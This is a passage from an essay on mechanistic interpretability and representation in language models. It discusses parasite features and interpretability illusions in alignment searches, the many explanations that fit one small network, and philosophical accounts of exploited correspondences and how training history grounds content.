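Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with grammar. The choice between "is" and "are" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on its gender. They imagine a language model that chooses correctly, and a copy with one extra unit that outputs −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. No later layer receives this value, so the two models always give the same outputs.

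A numerical example shows how a swap can exploit the extra unit. Suppose one direction in the layer controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are". We can then describe an activation vector by two numbers, the extra unit's value and the value along the verb direction. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (1, −1). The second number is −1 in both because both subjects are singular.

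1. Let *r* = (1, 0), so that the swap measures only the extra unit.
2. Let *w* = (1, 2), so that the swap also moves the vector along the verb direction.
3. With the man as base and the woman as source, the measured difference is 2. The new vector is (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 3), and the model writes "are".

The reverse swap gives (−1, −5), which still produces "is". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the unit that records gender.

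Sutter and colleagues' own version uses a single direction at 45 degrees to the other two, as a rotation requires. With the numbers above, the swap would move the man's vector only to (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". If the extra unit gave −3 and +3, the swap would move the vector to (0, 2) and produce "are". Rotations can therefore create parasite features too, if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart.

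They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs, another controls the output, and each group is compact enough. The stretch along the output direction, which is 2 in the example, must be large enough that a swap between groups changes the output, but small enough that a swap within a group does not. For a full match, the network's ordinary answers must already agree with the algorithm. The grammar example fails this condition, because the model still writes "is" after an unaltered sentence about a woman.

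### Agreement and addition in real models

Working language models have directions that separate sentences by gender, though they have no artificial gender unit. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences to make gender control the verb, and tested them on 50 others. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, swaps multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 with the extended map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the two factors were similar, at 12 and 13. Swapping a real feature, grammatical number, had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 74 in Pythia 1B.

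They also made a sentence's topic control Llama's verdict on its sentiment. For a sentence such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", that verdict should depend on the adjectives, but swapping in the difference between entertainment and food multiplied the odds of the intended verdict by about 37.

Nobody would propose that gender controls verb number, so the gender feature is unlikely to mislead a researcher. Addition is more troubling because other researchers had suggested that a model might use a carry variable to add. In one test, the base problem is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which does not. Replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

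Sutter and colleagues ran three checks on their match:

- They retrained the map so that the carry would change the answer by some number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition adds 3 whenever the ones digits carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries.
- They deleted the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.
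- They moved activation vectors to points all over the plane that the map had found and recorded the outputs. With real number agreement, sentences lay in the region that produces their own verb form. With the carry, the two groups of problems separated along one diagonal of the plane, and the output changed along the other.

The check with other numbers is the most persuasive. It works much like a control task for a probe. The deletion result is less conclusive because, as Sutter and colleagues note, models can compensate for missing parts. They also say the model might still store a carry variable non-linearly.

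Calling a feature parasitic also requires outside knowledge, because the two directions have to be causally independent. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that causal independence is hard to define in a deep network. For gender and verb number, they can rely on English grammar.

### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2023, using a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number *x*, and its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries *x* to the output.

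If the base input is 1 and the source is 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction midway between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although the swap did not change the third unit. The swap used the difference in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

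They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. They trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Swaps along these directions were meant to make the model respond as if the two names had changed places. At least 2,304 of the MLP layer's 3,072 dimensions are disconnected, so removing the disconnected part of a direction was a natural test.

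The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed on average. Values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed.

| Part swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the residual stream was genuine and the one in the MLP layer was an illusion. They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect.

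In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. In their example, the third unit of the small network, the part of the direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one unit that carries the signal.

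This calculation depends on using the connected part at its shortened length. If the swap replaces everything along that line, as Makelov and colleagues describe, the output becomes 5 and the third unit passes. But the midway direction passes too, because in a network with one output, only one direction affects that output. The small network therefore can't show whether the test is sound.

Wu and colleagues also point out that swaps in the MLP layer changed GPT-2's answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They regard this as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components can share a signal, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference is important even if it can't change the answer by itself.

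The disagreement is partly about which description of a network is right. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the small network's hidden layer can make the midway direction carry the signal. In GPT-2, a similar change would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream. Their distinction therefore depends on the network's division into components being more than a convenient description, much as Lewis's repair depends on some relations being natural.

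Sutter and colleagues treat Makelov's illusions as a special case of parasite features. A parasite feature's separating direction may have a real use elsewhere, and its output direction may be active in ordinary runs. Removing the disconnected part would not expose such a feature.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

The most suspicious number in the MLP results is the −8% for swapping the whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how one direction can have a larger effect than the layer that contains it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of a change's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole change. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the other parts must have a net effect in the opposite direction. If the effects added up exactly in the MLP layer, the remaining directions would contribute about −55%.

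On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so training selects directions whose effect the rest of the state would normally cancel. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared.

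They therefore recommend comparing each learned effect with the effect of swapping the whole state, which requires no training. All the searches used linear maps, so the restriction to linear maps did not prevent the inflated results.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even much simpler maps can leave many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations.

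They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways per circuit to interpret its units as logic gates. They also started with just two algorithms and looked for each one's variables in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These matches assigned each variable to its own units, without rotating the activation space.

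As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four tasks.

Limiting the maps can therefore make it false that some networks implement a given algorithm, but more than one algorithm may still fit the same network. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are far smaller than language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

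They also suggest that the dispute between Makelov and Wu is about what explanations are for. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network may accept several incompatible explanations, but these are a problem for someone who wants to know which steps the network normally takes.

### Keeping variables apart

Linearity may also be the wrong property to require. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study networks in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. Some training methods determine the blocks but not the coordinates inside them, so two networks can use different coordinates for the same block. Zaghw and colleagues ask which changes of coordinates are certain to preserve causal claims about the blocks.

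They prove that a change preserves every such claim if and only if it re-describes each block separately, apart from reordering the coordinates. The new description of a block can be arbitrarily non-linear, as long as it is invertible. But a rotation that mixes two blocks breaks at least one causal claim, even though it is linear.

Their counterexample has two true-or-false variables, X₁ and X₂. The new coordinates are Y₁, which is true when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is true, and Y₂, which equals X₂. Setting X₁ to false now means copying Y₂ into Y₁, so the intervention no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. Geiger and colleagues' translation of the circuit with the unused record mixes R and Y in almost the same way. This result gives a reason to exclude that translation if R and Y are separate blocks, and also to exclude a map that mixes the gender unit with the verb direction.

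But the theorem assumes that the blocks and the correct causal description are already known. The experiment was also small and used artificial data. Zaghw and colleagues discarded six of ten separately trained autoencoders because they reconstructed the data poorly, then transferred interventions from another autoencoder to the remaining four with little error.

### What linear maps can still show

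Researchers have used linear methods to make predictions that could have failed. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One method checked whether the model's internal states carried the key variables of an algorithm, and another used the values of those variables. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both methods predicted correctness better than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

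This is good evidence that the identified variables were informative. It doesn't prove that the model uses them exactly as the algorithm does, because a parasite feature can contain real information too. For example, the direction that separates addition problems with a carry from those without might help predict errors even if the model adds in some other way.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* reports a test on networks whose methods were known. The task was to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers built networks for six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. They then measured how well a linear map could turn one network's activations into another's. On a scale where 1 means that two methods are indistinguishable by this comparison, different sorting methods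 averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting methods. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs alone would hardly have revealed the difference.

A researcher who allows only linear maps still assumes that the network encodes information linearly. The search can't justify this assumption because it considers no other encoding. If the search fails, as it did when researchers looked for the carry with rotations, they can conclude that the variable is absent only if the network would have stored it linearly. If the search succeeds, they still need evidence that the network connects the direction they measured to the direction they moved.

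Linear encoding is easiest to defend for a language model's last layer, which affects predictions only through dot products with the token vectors. Earlier activations pass through many non-linear steps before they affect the output, so a researcher who assumes linear encoding there needs other evidence, such as successful predictions about new inputs.

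## Correspondences that a network uses

Another repair, besides restricting the alignment maps a researcher may use to match a network to an algorithm, is to require that the network itself use the match. Most philosophers who explain representation by structural matches agree that a match alone is not enough. They hold that internal states represent a domain only if the match helps explain how the system succeeds at some task. Such a match is called an exploited correspondence. Nicholas Shea developed this view in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), and Williams applies it to language models.

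The standard example is the rat's place cells, brain cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through these links in advance to find the shortest way to a goal in a maze. If the links didn't match the maze's layout, the rat would choose worse routes. Newman's construction can put a map of the maze on cells that have nothing to do with navigation, but the rat's choice of route doesn't depend on that map.

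### Sensitivity and success

Williams divides exploitation into two tests. A correspondence passes the sensitivity test if later processing responds to the relation among the internal states. Shea's example of one that fails uses the colour of neurons. If neurons differ slightly in hue, someone could match them with objects in the environment so that differences in hue mirror some relation among the objects. But no brain process takes differences in hue as input, so the hues don't represent that relation. The arbitrary rings on a network's random weights fail for the same reason.

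To pass the test, a network must respond to relations between its states, not just to individual states. A compass network that looks up each heading in a stored list fails, because it responds to every vector without using the ring. Williams notes that a well-known study of how GPT models store facts traced the effects of particular activations but didn't examine relations between them.

A correspondence passes the success test if the system does better at its tasks the more closely its internal structure matches the domain. Williams imagines that distances in the activation space of a frog's brain happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to the distances in its activation space, but the frog would catch just as many flies if the asteroids moved. The test also separates domains that share a structure. The compass layer's ring matches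 the four seasons as well as the four directions, but a network that has to give headings after a right turn succeeds because the ring matches the directions.

### Colours and places

Abdou and colleagues' colour study and Gurnee and Tegmark's maps are two of Williams's main examples of a match that a language model might exploit.

Abdou and colleagues started from a survey in which 51 Americans named each of 330 colour chips. They kept the 18 most common names and gave each a position in CIELAB, a colour space whose distances approximate perceived differences. They then used representational similarity analysis to compare the colour space with a language model's activations, computing Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, over the 153 pairs of names.

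When the names appeared in sentences from the web, the best layer of the model BERT scored 0.26. For two pairs of colours picked at random, this means that the more similar pair is the same in BERT as in the colour space roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A linear map from activations to colour coordinates fitted better, with a selectivity of up to 0.76 for BERT against a control task that shuffled the colours.

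Gurnee and Tegmark used much larger sets of inputs, including 39,585 places around the world and 19,838 in New York City. They probed Llama-2 and Pythia models already trained by other developers on general text. Williams writes instead that Gurnee and Tegmark trained the models on texts about places and events, which would matter for a theory that ties content to training. For the largest Llama-2 model, a linear probe explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world that were not used to fit it, but only 36% for places in New York. A non-linear probe did slightly better on the world (93%) and worse on New York (31%).

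Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the map might have come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model only has a separate direction for each country. A probe can then assign France's latitude to the France direction and Japan's to the Japan direction, which puts every place near the middle of its country. The model would represent which country a place is in, but the geography would come from the coordinates used to fit the probe.

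To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the proportion of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other countries but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes space, since it might still use a hierarchy of regions that don't follow national borders. They also altered individual units that track space or time, and regard the results as strong evidence that the model uses these features. But an effect from altering one unit doesn't show that later layers use the spatial relations among places.

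### A match with words

Even if a model exploits some structure in its activations, it may succeed because that structure matches text rather than the world. People use "turquoise" and "navy" in particular contexts, and the pattern of those contexts may resemble the arrangement of the colours. Activations that match the pattern of word use would then match the colours too. As Williams points out, the match with colours could be a side effect that contributes nothing to the model's success.

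Abdou and colleagues' own comparisons make this explanation plausible. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it, scored 0.23. Simple counts of which words occur within three words of each colour name scored 0.17. BERT scored 0.26 at its best layer but averaged 0.20 across layers, so its advantage over fastText on this measure is slight. Colour names that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" matched colour space less well. In preliminary tests, models trained on pictures as well as text gave similar results to models trained on text alone. Karkada and colleagues' circle of months also appears in simple word vectors.

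These results show that word statistics could produce the match, but not that the model exploits them. The statistics resemble colour space at least partly because people use colour words to describe colours, so a model might recover something about the colours as an efficient way to predict the words.

A critic who offers the rival explanation also has to specify a relation, because different statistics of text can favor different answers. "Australia" may occur with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", while "The capital of Australia is" is probably followed more often by "Canberra". If the critic can choose any statistical relation after seeing the activations, they will nearly always find one that fits. The same freedom made the claim that Newman objected to trivial.

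### Adding a vector

Williams's main evidence for sensitivity comes from a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models an example, such as a question about the capital of France with the answer "Paris", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activations, without which it would have answered "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu".

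This suggests that a relation between activation vectors, the step from a country to its capital, affects what the model does. The vector also came from the model's own processing, so it is less suspect than the directions behind parasite features, which researchers had trained to change an output.

But the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. In many others it moved the correct capital up the model's ranking of possible next words but didn't change the answer. The method failed less often at turning verbs into the past tense. That is a relation between words, so the mechanism can't by itself show that the model's country–capital relation concerns countries rather than their names.

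Williams goes slightly beyond the experiment and supposes that the model computes the step from "France" to "Paris" and then applies the same step to "Poland". He says this is speculative and that each proposed structure needs its own test. A model could use the step from countries to capitals without using the distances between its vectors for cities or colours.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, regard Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, as perhaps the most compelling case of an exploited correspondence. Linear probes could recover the contents of each square from the model's activations. When researchers changed a square in the activations from one player's to the other's, the model's predictions changed to fit what was legal on the altered board. Its success at predicting legal moves therefore seems to depend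 on a match between its activations and the board. Later work suggests that it tracks the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent method.

Millière and Buckner say it is more controversial whether ordinary language models exploit correspondences with the real world. Othello can't settle that question, because a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas ordinary text doesn't completely determine the state of the world and can be false or out of date.

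### Four criteria for activation structures

Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, divide exploitation more finely. They want to know which structures in the brain could account for the structure of conscious experience, such as the similarity of blue to purple. Although they don't discuss language models, their four criteria can also apply to activations in a network:

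- Sensitivity: changes in the structure affect later processing. Moving a neuron without altering its connections has no such effect, so the physical layout of neurons fails.
- Organization: the effects are systematic, with small changes making small differences and large changes making large ones. Paul Revere's signal of one lantern for an attack by land and two for an attack by sea fails, because the numbers are arbitrary. A lantern that shone more brightly for a larger army would pass.
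- Exploitation: later processes use the relations among states. A honeybee's dance has more wiggles for more distant nectar, but other bees respond to each dance separately and don't compare dances to work out how far apart two sources are.
- Contextualization: what a structure represents depends on the processing around it. The same two-dimensional space could represent colours, with axes for red–green and blue–yellow, or emotions, with axes for pleasantness and arousal.

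A network may not exploit a detailed structure even if a researcher can read it from the activations. Paßler and Doerig imagine a brain area in which similar colours produce similar patterns of activity, followed by a process that keeps only the strongest signal. After that step, the signal for orange is as different from the signal for red as it is from the signal for blue.

The colour study measures a match without changing any activations, so it can't show that a model meets even the sensitivity criterion. The vector-addition study provides some evidence for sensitivity and organization, since the same change often has a corresponding effect for different countries. It also provides some evidence for exploitation, because the added vector moves the model from one state to a related one, much as the quarter turn does in the compass network. Contextualization is harder to establish for a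 text-only model because its inputs and outputs are words whether it deals with the world or only with text.

### When Poland moves its capital

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this difficulty in 2020 with an imagined octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' messages without seeing the coconuts they mention. If a language model's tasks involve only text, only a correspondence between its representations and text seems able to explain its success.

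Williams replies that people can describe the same text-based task in different ways. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, so it still gives "Warsaw" as the capital. That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people usually write, because the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw".

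The model's weights, activations and output are the same whether its task is described as naming capitals or as predicting text. But success at naming capitals depends on a match with the actual capitals, while success at prediction depends on a match with what people write. The success test therefore gives no result until someone specifies the task.

A researcher could choose what counts as success. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding takes this approach in a related account of representation, but it makes the content of a representation depend partly on the researcher's choice. Williams follows Shea and defines success by the system's past. An outcome is successful if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour, through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by keeping the system in existence. For example, frogs snap at small, black, moving things because such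 things were usually nutritious flies, so a frog that catches a small, black, moving thing of another kind has failed.

A standard of success also makes it possible for a representation to be wrong, which most philosophers think a representation must be able to be. Millière and Buckner describe how to look for errors once a theory supplies the standard. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and editing them to encode "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. A similar experiment could test whether a wrong answer about a capital came from a wrong internal state.

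### Pre-training and fine-tuning

In pre-training, a model predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The algorithm rewards a false but common continuation just as it does a true one. Developers then often fine-tune the model on human preferences. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices and provides the reward. If people prefer accurate answers, accuracy helps explain the model's behavior.

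Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, and that fine-tuning can add the task of giving true answers. After the change of capital, the answer "Warsaw" would be a success for the first model and a failure for a model fine-tuned for accuracy.

The task still doesn't determine which correspondence the model uses. A pre-trained model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For instance, to imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capital and then choose a wrong one. Another model might reach the same prediction from word patterns alone.

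Williams proposes an experiment to tell these models apart. A researcher would adjust the activations at some layer to match the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the relations between the words. Countries such as Australia and Nigeria would help to distinguish the two sets of relations, because their names may be more often associated with a city other than the capital. The researcher would then check which adjustment does more to help a pre-trained model produce probable text, or a model fine-tuned for truth produce accurate text.

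A 2023 study by Yida Chen and colleagues comes close to this. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then moved the activations for a city towards or away from its correct position. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while moving them towards it helped only slightly. Williams raises two problems. The models had only been pre-trained, so on his account the researchers should have measured whether answers were probable, not whether they were true. They also didn't test a competing match between the activations and word statistics, which moving the activations away from the city's correct position could disrupt too.

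The colour and map studies also used models that had not been fine-tuned on human preferences. Most of the structural evidence in this debate therefore comes from models whose training gives the weaker case for thinking that their representations are about the world.

### The objection from selection history

Some critics doubt that either kind of training supplies the right history. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, argues that activation vectors in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's answers. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, raises a similar objection. Theories that base content on selection became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for success at tasks such as feeding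 and fleeing. Training selects language models for adequate language, so Cojocariu thinks the models get their connection to the world only second-hand, from human raters.

The objection is strong in the Polish example because raters who haven't heard about the move will reward "Warsaw" and reject "Kraków". Their feedback then matches their beliefs instead of the facts.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) predates the 2026 paper but suggests several replies to it. One is that people also depend on others for much of what they can represent. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because others have told them about it. A connection to the world borrowed from others may therefore be good enough. This reply helps explain how information about the world reaches the model, but the model's states also need to have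 the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning can give a model's internal states the function of tracking facts. Suppose judges rank answers only by how true they are. Training then favours internal states because they help the model give true answers, so tracking the relevant facts becomes their function. A model can have such states and still make mistakes, just as a heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping blood.

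The analogy with animals is less helpful when a rater's beliefs come between the facts and the reward. A frog gets no food from a black pellet, whatever it looks like, but a model gets the same reward for a falsehood that the rater believes as for a truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the facts explain why most raters' beliefs are true, and so explain the rewards indirectly. The disagreement would then be about how far back along the causal chain to look. The reply would be stronger if raters checked answers against reliable sources, or if scoring were automatic and didn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a program to see whether it works.

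Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that pre-training might favour internal states because those states track something in the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. They cite Othello-GPT as evidence, but expect this to happen in language models only in limited domains. Their argument is a reason to look for such states, though in many cases a model may predict text more efficiently from word statistics.

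In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a fairly marginal procedure that doesn't explain why language models are so impressive, decided whether they can represent anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that ability and meaning are separate matters, because simple animals have meaningful internal states and a system could produce impressive outputs without any. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that a model can have some kinds of competence about the world, including understanding, even if its states aren't directed at the world.

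### Identical networks with different content

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to be exactly those of a fully trained one. The two models would produce the same activation vectors and the same answers to every question, but training never selected the random model's states for anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account relies on this history, so they accept that the random model's states don't represent anything and that none of its answers counts as correct or incorrect.

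In a second case, a model happens to reach the same weights through pre-training alone. Its states could represent whatever pre-training gave them the function of representing, but not what fine-tuning led the other model's states to represent, because this model was never fine-tuned.

The exploitation view excludes arbitrary relations and irrelevant domains only by making content depend on a system's tasks and, on Shea's account, on the history that fixed those tasks. Neither is part of the geometry of activations, so the view goes well beyond structure. A researcher who knew every weight and activation in a network would still need to know how it was trained, and for what, to say whether "Warsaw" was a mistake.
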